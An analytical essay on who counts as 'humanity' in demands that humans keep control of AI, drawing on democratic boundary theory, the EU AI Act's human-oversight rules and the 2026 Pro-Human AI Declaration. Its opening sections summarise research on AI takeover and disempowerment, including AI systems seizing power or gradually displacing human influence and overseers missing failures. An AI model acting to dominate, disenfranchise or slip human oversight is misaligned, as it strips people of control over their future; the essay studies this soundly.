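# Who Counts as Humanity When Humans Are Supposed to Control the Future of AI

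## What a human-control test leaves undefined

"Humanity must remain in control" is a common demand in writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026 is a recent example. Academics, governments and AI companies all discuss the danger of losing control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI among the companies whose safety policies address it. Used as a standard, the demand becomes a human-control test, under which the transition to advanced AI counts as a success only if humanity keeps control over its own future.

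Nobody can apply this test without first defining "humanity". Suppose one dictator commands every powerful AI system on Earth. The world passes on one reading, because a human is in control, and fails on another, because some eight billion people have no say. People who hold these two readings can agree on every fact about the dictator and the machines and still disagree about how many humans must share control before humanity has it. They can also disagree about whether humanity includes people not yet born, a copy of someone's brain running on a computer, or an AI system with a vote.

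### Control as setting and getting goals

The word "control" is also used loosely. Chin and colleagues observe that even people who discuss loss of control at length seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. By this definition, an honest player doesn't control the lottery because they cannot win reliably, and nobody controls the sunrise because it comes whatever anyone does.

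Whoever sets the goals is an entity, in their vocabulary, and whatever the entity uses to reach them is a system. A delivery company is an entity, and its trucks, drivers and management are its system. Each driver is also a smaller entity, with a route to finish and a truck to do it in. To be in control, an entity needs four things:

- The ability to set goals and to reset them later. A firm that adopts an AI-generated strategy without checking it against its own priorities has given up part of this.
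- A working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Humanity ran one when people noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and carried the ban out.
- Requisite variety, a term from cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and organisms) for having enough capacity to cope with whatever the surroundings throw up. The payments company Klarna ran short of it after handing much of its customer service to an AI system. Routine queries went quickly, unusual ones went badly, and the company had to promise to rehire staff.
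- Goal alignment. The goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole, so a driver who cares nothing for the schedule can defeat the company's promise to deliver on time.

The list does not include control over AI systems. People could be in control in this sense without directing any AI, as long as they still got what they set out to get. They could also lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance if fake AI-generated evidence overwhelmed the courts.

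Chin and colleagues treat control as always relative to who has it and at what level. One group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it, and a person who misses a train has lost control of their morning but not of their life. They therefore consider the question of whether humans are in control ambiguous until someone specifies which humans and what they control.

Chin and colleagues' framework is strained when applied to the whole species, as they more or less admit. They write that humanity has "no defined locus of authority" and that its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. They still want to speak of humanity setting goals, and their examples are the Millennium Development Goals, the Sustainable Development Goals and the Kyoto Protocol. Those are agreements among governments, and someone living under a dictatorship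 barely took part in them. The term "entity" isn't limited to human beings either. It covers any biological, cyber-physical or social actor that can set goals, and Chin and colleagues are willing to include sufficiently goal-directed AI systems. Their definition of control would therefore fit a joint society of people and AI systems as well as a purely human one. It explains what it means for a population to have control but leaves open which population should have it.

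### Losing control at a stroke, or by degrees

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three ways people might be disempowered if AI systems seized power. Domination is illegitimate power over people, the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not. A basketball coach's power over the team is not domination, because the team consents to it and it is used for the team's good. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build decent lives by getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement happens to the species as a whole, when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation and AI systems play the key role instead.

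People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. They might eat well, love their families and have no effect on where civilisation is heading. This is the case in which tests of human control and tests of human welfare are most likely to give different results.

Under Bales's definition of disenfranchisement, influence counts as human whether people exercise it by democratic consultation or it comes from "the dictatorial whims of a single human", so a world ruled by a human dictator is not disenfranchised. He mentions the possibility that a few people use AI to disempower everyone else, but sets it aside, along with most of the question of whether a given form of disempowerment is bad. That is reasonable in a paper about what AI systems might do to humans, but a test of success that borrows his definition would also count one dictator's rule as human control.

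Humans can lose control gradually, without a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary improvements in AI can erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state. People steer these systems partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because states and firms need people to do the work. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it, which is why Chin and colleagues describe the process as an accumulation of local and often rational delegations.

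People still disagree about how likely this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, groups several such accounts and identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while human influence declines. It cites one of them as predicting a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy up to a tipping point. Someone who doubts the forecast can still use the concept, since a test of success has to be able to classify a slow loss even if no one expects one.

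A human-control test needs a way to distinguish permanently losing control from temporarily handing it over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human agency as a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong and effective influence). It defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on machines does not meet this definition, and neither does a temporary delegation or interruption. The requirement that humans can never regain influence is close to lock-in, the field's term for an arrangement that later people cannot undo even if they want to.

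Some people would welcome extensive delegation to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply to Kulveit and colleagues, criticizes them for treating such delegation as bad in itself. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an AI system with the right aims might handle hard problems better and so increase "our effective control of the situation". The set-and-get definition supports only part of this argument. A trustworthy delegate does help people get their goals, but they stay in control only if they can keep setting those goals, including the goal of taking the job back. The reply also leaves "our" undefined, which is the same gap as in the sentence about humanity.

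### Operators, beneficiaries and the controlling population

Much of the confusion comes from using "humans" for people in different positions. An operator is a person who supervises a particular AI system, whether or not they represent anyone else. A beneficiary is a being whose interests others must respect, whether or not it shares control. The controlling population is the set of beings whose control counts as human control under a given standard. In the delivery company, the driver is an operator, the customer waiting for a parcel is a beneficiary, and the people who can change the company's goals are its controlling population.

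Many human operators can take part in a process without anyone controlling it. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler it called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Chin and colleagues report that, according to the company's own investigation, staff had allegedly asked a generative AI tool for a rhyming phrase and got the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed off without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan afterwards without submitting it for approval. Even if all seven had done their jobs perfectly, they would have been acting for Starbucks. A human in the loop represents humanity only if some further arrangement gives them that role.

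The line between beneficiaries and the controlling population is more contested. In a chapter of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (ed. Bowman, 2022), the political philosopher David Miller gives the example of a job appointment. The selection committee should weigh each candidate's interests and merits fairly, but nobody thinks the candidates should sit on the committee. Having a great deal at stake gives them a claim to consideration, but not to a vote.

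Saunders argues in *Defining the demos* (2012) that only agents can take part in democratic procedures, because those procedures are a way for a people to act. Some beings, such as newborn babies, have interests without being agents. Somebody else might take part on a baby's behalf. Arrhenius, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, mentions proxies for those who cannot join in a democratic process but will be affected by it, such as future generations. A proxy moves a being some way from beneficiary towards member, and how far depends on who chose the proxy and whether the proxy has power over the decision or can only speak.

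### Four rules that a test needs

Naming a controlling population requires settling four things, not just saying who belongs to it. All four are familiar from ordinary associations.

The membership rule determines who belongs. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) uses the example of a school's parent–teacher association, which is normally open to parents and teachers at that school but not to the neighbours.

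The weighting rule sets how much each member's say counts. A tennis club may give each member one vote, while a company's shareholders usually vote in proportion to their shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "one person, one vote" as a merely formal equality, and deeper kinds of equality are possible. "One person, one vote" also becomes ambiguous once minds can be copied, because "one person" might then mean each copy or each original.

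The sufficiency rule sets how much of the population must share control before the whole population counts as having it. For example, a residents' association may need a quarter of its households present before a decision binds the street. In the dictator's world, the dictator is a member of the population by any definition, so whether the population has control depends only on whether one member is enough.

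The admission rule sets who may add new members and how. Many clubs, for example, require two existing members to sponsor a newcomer. Humanity has so far had an unusually loose rule, under which parents can have children without asking everyone else. This has disturbed the balance of power relatively little because children arrive slowly, cost a lot to raise and grow up to disagree with their parents.

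The rules for membership and vote weighting have to work together. For example, a club might have 100 members with equal votes and let any member admit as many friends as they like. If one member admits 101 friends who always vote as their sponsor wishes, the friends are a majority of the 201 members and the sponsor controls the club, though nobody has broken either rule. A standard that requires equal votes but doesn't limit admission would therefore give the other 99 members little protection.

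### The boundary problem

A vote cannot settle on its own who counts as humanity, because somebody must first draw up a list of voters. If the list itself needs a vote, that vote needs an earlier list, and so on without end. Political theorists have called this the boundary problem since the political scientist Frederick Whelan wrote about it in 1983. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings had made the same point in 1956, when he wrote that the people cannot decide anything until someone has decided who they are.

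The difficulty would be practical in a world with uploads, which are minds run on computers by copying the structure and function of particular human brains. The result of a referendum on whether uploads may vote could depend on whether uploads take part in it. Either result would be the will of the people under some definition of who the people are.

In *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021) think the problem of deciding who belongs to the demos (the people who rule in a democracy) is less deep than it looks. They distinguish three problems that share this name. The procedural problem is the regress just described. The conceptual problem is that the idea of democracy does not imply any particular membership. The value-focused problem is that the reasons for wanting democracy do not imply one either.

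Their answer to the regress is that a decision can be democratic even if the rules for making it were not chosen democratically. Suppose a monarch who is about to give up the throne decrees that everyone shall have a fair and equal chance to argue and vote, and the people then decide something unanimously after a full debate. Their decision is democratic even though nobody voted on the decree, and even if they would have voted it down. The argument seems right, and it removes a paradox, but it does not show that the monarch included the right people, because it would end the regress just as well if he had left out half the country.

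Robert Dahl, a leading American theorist of democracy, argued against the view that a group can be democratic regardless of who its members are. He asked readers to suppose that the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, ran its internal affairs democratically. Its rule over everyone else would still not be democratic, however fairly its members voted among themselves, so the choice of who is included needs a justification beyond fair voting within the group.

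Miller adds that a boundary has three dimensions: the constituency (the people who may take part), the domain (the territory and people to whom the decisions apply) and the scope (the matters up for decision). Oxford City Council, for example, decides about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services. When the three don't match, one can enlarge the constituency, shrink the domain or narrow the scope. States sometimes shrink the domain by splitting up. A test that concerns the whole future of humanity has everyone as its domain and close to everything as its scope. That leaves much less room to reduce either, so a mismatch has to be fixed almost entirely by changing the constituency.

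### Those affected and those subjected

Democratic theorists have two leading proposals for defining that constituency. One, the all-affected principle, gives a say to everyone whom a decision affects. An early version appears in the Codex of Justinian ("What touches all similarly must be approved by all"), but the modern form comes from Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions "should have the right to participate in that government". Fung and Gray recount that he thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but began to worry about it almost immediately. It seemed to require a different electorate for every question, and it might give more votes to people who pay more tax. He also recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because those elections mattered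 so much to them.

In a 2007 article on the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, the political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. He says "possibly" because whom a decision actually affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are, so nobody can use the outcome to decide who gets to vote. If we apply Goodin's reading to decisions about advanced AI, it is hard to see who would be left out.

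The main objection concerns the selection committee. Miller argues that the principle needs an explanation of why having interests at stake should give people a right to take part, and that the usual explanations fall short. If the vote is meant to protect people's interests, it often fails, because a minority can be outvoted every time. If it is meant to show respect, decision-makers can usually do that by giving people's interests due weight. The objection works well for job applicants, who can apply elsewhere. It is weaker when a single set of decisions is final and people have no alternative, which is the situation writers on lock-in have in mind.

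Dahl later also gave the classic wording of the rival proposal, the all-subjected principle. His 1989 version gives membership to "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association". The principle is justified by personal autonomy. Laws that others can enforce against a person shape that person's life and carry a risk of domination, and a vote gives some protection. The principle also seems to produce a more manageable electorate, because a law affects far more people than have to obey it.

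Goodin denies that the electorate stays manageable. States now criminalise terrorism and drug trafficking wherever they occur, so people everywhere are subject to the laws of countries they have never visited. Miller replies that few non-Americans knew, before Goodin pointed it out, that they were liable to American prosecution for crimes they might hypothetically commit, and that this kind of subjection hardly affects their lives. Miller's argument seems stronger. But he himself raises an objection that is more serious for a human-control test, which is that the principle takes the decision-making body for granted. It can be used to decide who should have a vote in a government that already rules over certain people, but not whether a body with that much power should exist or who should be on it at the founding.

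A third proposal, the affinity principle, generally gets the least support from theorists. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* defines it as giving a say to all and only those who share national, social or cultural affinities. Yet "humanity must remain in control" resembles this principle more than the other two, because being affected by a decision or subjected to it doesn't depend on species. A test that reserves control for humans relies on either membership in the same species or a shared cultural inheritance. Its defenders need to explain which, since a digital mind brought up on human culture might have the inheritance without being biologically human.

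### Six test futures

Six imagined outcomes make the differences between membership rules easier to see. Advanced AI exists in all of them.

1. People without any cognitive enhancement keep the power to correct AI systems. They use it through governments that they elect and can remove.

2. The people alive at the time of the transition agree on a set of rules for AI and for the society around it. Nobody afterwards can undo those rules, however many people want to.

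3. A small group of people, whose intelligence technology has raised far above the ordinary human range, directs the AI systems. Everyone else can object but cannot overrule them.

4. Uploads multiply until they are the large majority of voters, and they outvote biological humans whenever the two groups disagree. The biological humans live well.

5. People agree to hand over control to digital minds that are not copies of anyone but that took shape from human language, art and thought. The digital minds accept, and from then on they govern.

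6. Humans and AI systems live under a constitution that they share. Members of both groups vote.

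## The EU AI Act: which humans oversee a high-risk system

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including systems for hiring staff, scoring credit, assessing asylum claims and deciding who gets public benefits. The overseers must be "natural persons", the legal term for individual humans, as distinct from "legal persons" such as companies.

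The Act has a rule about which humans must oversee a high-risk system, but it describes operators. It has no rule about who counts as humanity, and a product safety law didn't need one. The Act is still useful here because it shows how much human control a law can create by giving powers to particular people.

### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page that carries the law as amended up to 27 July 2026, sets out the main duty. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

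- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene while it is running, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

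Nothing on this list lets the overseer change the system's purpose. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the overseer runs a control loop that serves goals set by someone else. The oversight also has a narrow stated aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A system that never harmed anyone could fully meet that aim even if the people living with it had no say in its purpose.

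How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where people use it. The provider can build the means of oversight into the system, specify measures for the customer to put in place, or do both. This leaves much of the detail to guidance and technical standards. Spain's AI supervisory agency, for example, has written a *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed against a list, nobody may act on a match until at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The exception therefore covers settings where a mistake may do the most harm, since a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

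Police face a different check when they search recorded footage for a particular suspect. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decision a court can review. They don't need it for the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts tied to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. They also may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone solely on the system's output. A judge who authorises the search doesn't work for the police, whereas an ordinary overseer usually works for the organisation that uses the system.

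### One benefits decision, person by person

The organisation using a high-risk system is its "deployer". VDE, a German technical association, quotes the Act's definition, under which a deployer can be a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". The deployer can therefore be a company or a ministry, but Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to human beings who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources.

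The amended AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Suppose a national benefits agency buys such a system to identify payments it should reclaim. The system marks one woman's housing benefit as overpaid, a caseworker approves the result, and the agency sends her a bill. The table shows what the Act gives each person involved.

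| Person | Power over the system | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Developer at the software company (provider) | Designs it, and helps decide which means of oversight to build in | None specific to this role |
| Head of the benefits agency (deployer) | Adopts it, appoints the overseer, suspends its use | None specific to this role |
| Caseworker (overseer) | Disregards or reverses a result, stops the system | Whistleblower protection when reporting a breach of the Act |
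| Woman who receives the bill (affected person) | None | Notice that the agency uses the system on her, an explanation, a right to complain |
| Official at the market surveillance authority (regulator) | Orders corrections, withdrawal or recall | None specific to this role |
| Official at an equality body | Obtains documents and asks the regulator to test the system | None specific to this role |
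| Voter | None directly, but helps choose the legislators who can change the Act | The same right to complain as anyone else |

The caseworker's position is weaker than the table suggests. Articles 14 and 26 don't require overseers to be independent of the deployer. The caseworker may report to a manager who has a target for money recovered, and may have four minutes per file. EU whistleblower rules cover a caseworker who reports a breach of the Act, but not one who only overrides the machine more often than the manager would like. A good agency will back its caseworkers anyway, and if an agency doesn't, a regulator can point to Article 26, which requires overseers to have the necessary "authority" and "support".

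The regulator has much more power. If the market surveillance authority finds that a system breaches the Act, it can order the provider or the agency to correct the system, take it off the market or recall it. They get at most 15 working days, and if they miss the deadline, the authority can restrict or ban the system. It can also order changes to a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These powers can protect everyone the product is used on, not just the people whose files a caseworker is handling when they stop the system.

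The woman who gets the bill can do none of this. The agency must tell her it is using the system on her. If she thinks the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, *Article 86* of the Act entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in the decision and the decision's main elements. A caseworker's approval doesn't remove this right, because the right covers any decision the deployer takes "on the basis of" the system's output. The right doesn't apply to systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can create further exceptions.

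The explanation doesn't cancel the woman's bill, and any power to overturn the decision comes from other laws. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. If they are, she can use what she learns in an appeal. An article for AlgoSoc, a research programme, predicts that Article 86 will have a limited effect in practice, partly because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

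She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, as can any person or company with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it decides what to do next.

In Miller's example, job applicants deserve fair consideration but not a seat on the selection committee. Applicants are in much the same position when an employer uses a high-risk system to sort their applications, and the Act treats them as beneficiaries. That seems right for a decision about one job or one bill. Most people would not want claimants to decide their own claims, and someone who objects to the whole system can still campaign to change the law.

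### When the duties begin

None of the duties in Article 14 or Article 26 applies yet. They were due to start for most listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July, the National Law Review reports. The EU delayed the duties so that guidance and standards would be ready to help companies comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

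The new start date for the high-risk rules is 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, which include hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices.

Under the redline's text of Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for older systems used by private employers. A company that uses a hiring system from before December 2027 might therefore never have to appoint an overseer for it if its design doesn't change significantly. This may be rare because AI products are often updated, but that depends on what counts as a significant change.

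The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), written by Austria's Sozialministerium before the Omnibus, gave it as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86, so on a plain reading people have had the right since then. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The agency could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027. It could also rely on Article 111, which exempts older systems from the whole Act, not just the oversight rules. The woman's lawyer would reply that legislators could have listed the right among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to delay it. That is a reasonable reply, but the agency's argument from Article 111 looks hard to rebut if its system is old.

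### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. A forum essay, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, gives a reason to expect overseers to catch a low share. People come to trust an accurate system, and research has found that people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails. The essay infers that more capable systems are harder to supervise.

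For example, suppose the benefits system makes 10,000 recommendations a month, of which 100 are wrong, and caseworkers catch 60 of those. A new version makes only 10 mistakes a month. Because the caseworkers now see an error only once in a thousand files, they relax and catch 2 of the 10. Claimants are much better off, because 8 wrong decisions get through instead of 40, but the caseworkers' catch rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. If a change in the benefit rules then causes the system to make 500 mistakes in a month, 400 people will get wrong decisions, compared with 200 at the old catch rate.

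In an ordinary month, the new version serves the aim of Article 14 better than the old one because fewer people come to harm. The old version might still do better on a human-control test, because people have become less able to notice and correct a failure. A regulator who checked only how many claimants were harmed would miss this decline until an uncorrected failure raised that number.

The essay claims that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. The first claim is too harsh, since the article names automation bias and requires the system to come with what overseers need to stay aware of it. The second claim seems right, because people can know about a bias and still have it, especially after a long day of correct recommendations. An agency could do more by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many its caseworkers catch. A regulator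 could reasonably treat such a count as evidence of effective oversight, but Article 14 does not specifically require one.

Some firms may not train their overseers at all. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, warns that when teams have to show who oversees a system, they tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. This is a practitioner's impression, without numbers, but it fits the Starbucks Korea case, where some approvers didn't open the attachments.

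### Oversight by an employee and control by a people

One could still argue that laws like this provide some collective control. The caseworker can stop the system because legislators required it, and voters chose those legislators. Parliament's position on the Omnibus passed by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. The Omnibus also shows that the legislature can change its AI rules, and that ability matters more for control than any single rule. It postponed some duties and added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

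*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supports this view, arguing that people who delegate to AI may still keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the benefits case, the agency can replace its software and Parliament can revise the law. By that standard, Europeans who delegate much of this casework to machines have not lost control of it.

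A sceptic would answer that an employee's approval is not evidence of control by humanity, because the caseworker, like the staff at Starbucks Korea, acts for an employer. A dictatorship could copy Article 14 word for word and enforce it honestly. Every high-risk system would have a trained overseer and a working stop button, but the dictator alone would decide what the systems are for. The oversight would be as good as Europe's, and the people would still have no control. A democracy that banned AI from benefits decisions would have no overseers there, since there would be nothing to oversee, but its people would have plenty of control over how the state uses AI.

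Overseers are therefore neither sufficient for collective control nor always necessary for it. The sceptic is right that an overseer's approval is not itself collective control, but the defender of the Act is right that the legislature provides some, because voters can remove the people who wrote the Act. Overseers help put the legislators' decisions into effect, so if they approve everything without scrutiny, voters get less of what they voted for.

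Even at its best, human oversight under the Act gives control to only part of humanity. The Act covers AI systems for assessing asylum applications. It binds the officials who decide the case and gives the applicant some protection, though the applicant may lose the second human check on a biometric match. But asylum seekers normally can't vote in European elections, so they have no share in making the law. Under the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone governed by binding decisions, their exclusion is a flaw in the membership rule that better training for overseers would not fix.

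### Enhanced people and uploads

Companies can deploy high-risk systems and file complaints about them, but Articles 14 and 26 reserve oversight for "natural persons". A firm therefore can't meet the requirement by appointing another company or a second AI system as the overseer. It can give the human overseer an AI assistant, and many firms probably will.

People with technologically enhanced intelligence would almost certainly qualify, because they were natural persons before the enhancement and neither article sets an upper limit on ability. The competence requirement might even favour them. If future systems became so complex that only enhanced people could properly understand them, Article 26 would require deployers to appoint only enhanced people. The third test future, in which a small enhanced group directs the AI systems and nobody else can overrule it, could then fully satisfy Article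 14.

Uploads are much harder to classify. Suppose the caseworker dies and the agency runs an upload of her brain, which remembers the training and does the job as well as she did. If the point of the law is to have someone who understands the system and can resist it, the upload seems to qualify. But the drafters used "natural person" to separate human beings from organisations, and an upload is neither in the ordinary sense. A court might decide that the upload is an AI system. The agency would then need a human overseer for the upload, with a stop button that, on some views of uploads, would interrupt a person's life. A statute that denied legal personhood to AI systems would make that ruling more likely if courts read it to include uploads.

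Copying would also complicate biometric checks. Two copies of one upload, running on separate machines, could each confirm a match. If each copy is a natural person, the agency has met the requirement for two people. But the second check is useful because a different person may notice what the first one missed, and two new copies of the same original would tend to miss the same things. A court could fix this by counting originals instead of copies, which would amount to adopting a weighting rule.

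A court ruling on whether uploads are natural persons would also affect how the Act protects them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess whether "natural persons" are eligible for benefits, and the entry on hiring uses the same term. If uploads are not natural persons, they can't oversee the system that decides on benefits. A system that assessed only uploads would also fall outside the benefits entry, and unless another entry covered it, the Act wouldn't require anyone to oversee it for the uploads' protection.

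## The Pro-Human AI Declaration of 2026

The AI Act gives particular people powers over particular AI systems. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) begins with a much broader demand: "Humanity must remain in control." The institute is an American think tank best known for its 2023 open letter, which asked AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for six months. The declaration has no legal force. It firmly excludes AI systems from the group that should be in control, but gives little guidance on which humans belong to that group.

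### How a coalition wrote it

In January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a Marriott in New Orleans. Guests didn't know who else was coming until they walked in, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), a report for The Verge. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, said this was deliberate, because she had seen corporate interests come to dominate similar events.

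According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the meeting ratified a text that participants had worked on at several earlier workshops. Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position. The institute published the result on 4 March.

The declaration's website now lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has signed too.

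Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the declaration's principles, and the preamble in the Future of Life Institute's PDF version carries only the institute's name. Among the organisations that added comments, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, wants work to be central to AI policy, and the Project Liberty Institute expects the provisions on liability and competition to need more detail. Neither comment addresses who counts as humanity.

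The 33 principles come under five headings:

- Keeping humans in charge (7 principles), including an off-switch for powerful systems and a conditional prohibition on superintelligence
- Avoiding concentration of power (6), including opposition to monopolies and to lock-in
- Protecting the human experience (7), mostly about children, relationships and the labelling of AI-generated content
- Human agency and liberty (6), including privacy and the ban on AI personhood
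- Responsibility and accountability for AI companies (7), including criminal penalties for some executives.

### Delegation without membership

The declaration states that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood". Legal personhood is different from a share in political control, since companies and children are legal persons but can't vote. However, an AI system without legal rights could hardly have a right to vote, so in practice the ban keeps AI systems out of the controlling population. The sixth test future, in which humans and AI systems vote under a shared constitution, therefore fails.

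People may still hand decisions to AI systems, because the first principle lets humans choose "how and whether to delegate". But under the principle against lock-in, AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". Together, the two principles let people delegate a great deal as long as they can take the decisions back. The fifth test future, in which people agree to be governed by digital minds, fails if the handover is permanent. It would be harder to judge if people could dismiss their digital governors.

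The declaration also contains part of a sufficiency rule. It says that major decisions about AI's role in society "require democratic support", and that a decree from a company or government can't replace that support. A dictator who commanded every AI system would not meet this requirement.

The declaration doesn't specify whose democratic support counts. If American voters approved a plan to let AI systems run most of the world's financial markets, it would have democratic support in only one country but affect all of them. The Future of Life Institute has also used "humanity" loosely. When it released an earlier statement against superintelligence in 2025, its co-founder Anthony Aguirre complained that no developer had been "asking humanity if this is OK" and added, "We did". The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which quotes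 him, accompanied a poll of Americans.

### Enhanced people, uploads and people not yet born

The only passage directly relevant to enhanced people is in the preamble, where the institute objects to an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". The PDF also links to "The Merge", an essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman about humans merging with machines, which suggests that the institute had such plans in mind. But someone can oppose an alteration without excluding the people who have undergone it, just as someone can oppose designer babies and still expect them to have the vote as adults.

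The declaration rules out the third test future, in which a small enhanced group directs the AI systems and nobody else can overrule it, because such a group would lack democratic support whether or not its members were enhanced. None of the declaration's principles covers the harder case, in which most people have enhanced themselves and regularly outvote the rest.

Participants at the meeting discussed what makes someone a person, but none of their reasoning made it into the principles. *Keep the Future Human*, an account by Richardson, the communications director of an organisation that signed, reports that they based personhood on vulnerability, interdependence and relationships of love and community, as well as rationality. An enhanced woman who loves her family would easily qualify. According to the account, participants also held that AI cannot reproduce the relational and moral capacities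 of humans. If that is the reason for leaving AI systems out, the exclusion depends on a factual claim that could turn out to be false.

The declaration leaves a much bigger gap for uploads because it doesn't define "AI system". Suppose a doctor dies and her family has her brain uploaded. If the upload is an AI system, it must identify itself as "artificial, nonhuman, and not a professional", so she would have to tell her children that she isn't human and her patients that she isn't a doctor. Human operators would need a way to shut her down promptly. Her makers couldn't legitimately design her to copy herself, which would block one route to the fourth test future, in which uploads multiply until they outvote biological humans. If she isn't an AI system, none of these limits applies, and the declaration has no vote-weighting rule to stop each copy of her from casting a full vote.

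The declaration's principle against lock-in protects future people, but they have no share in today's decisions. The principle covers "humanity's future options" as well as "our agency", so it extends beyond people alive now. Only living people can give democratic support, and the declaration provides no proxy for anyone else. Future people are beneficiaries until they are born and grow up, when they presumably become members.

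Their protection also has a gap, because the principle as written covers only AI development. In the second test future, the people alive at the time of the transition adopt rules that nobody can later undo. If AI systems enforce those rules, AI development has closed off humanity's options and the future violates the principle. But if people restrain AI with a constitution that nobody can amend, one could argue that the constitution closed off those options, so the principle doesn't apply.

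### Whether not building such minds settles the question

The ban on personhood also includes an unusual provision that people should not design AI systems that "deserve personhood". If every developer complies, no AI system will ever have a good claim to a share in control, and nobody will have to decide whether to grant one. This is a respectable way to handle a hard question, because a company doesn't wrong a mind by deciding not to build it, just as a couple don't wrong a child by deciding not to have one.

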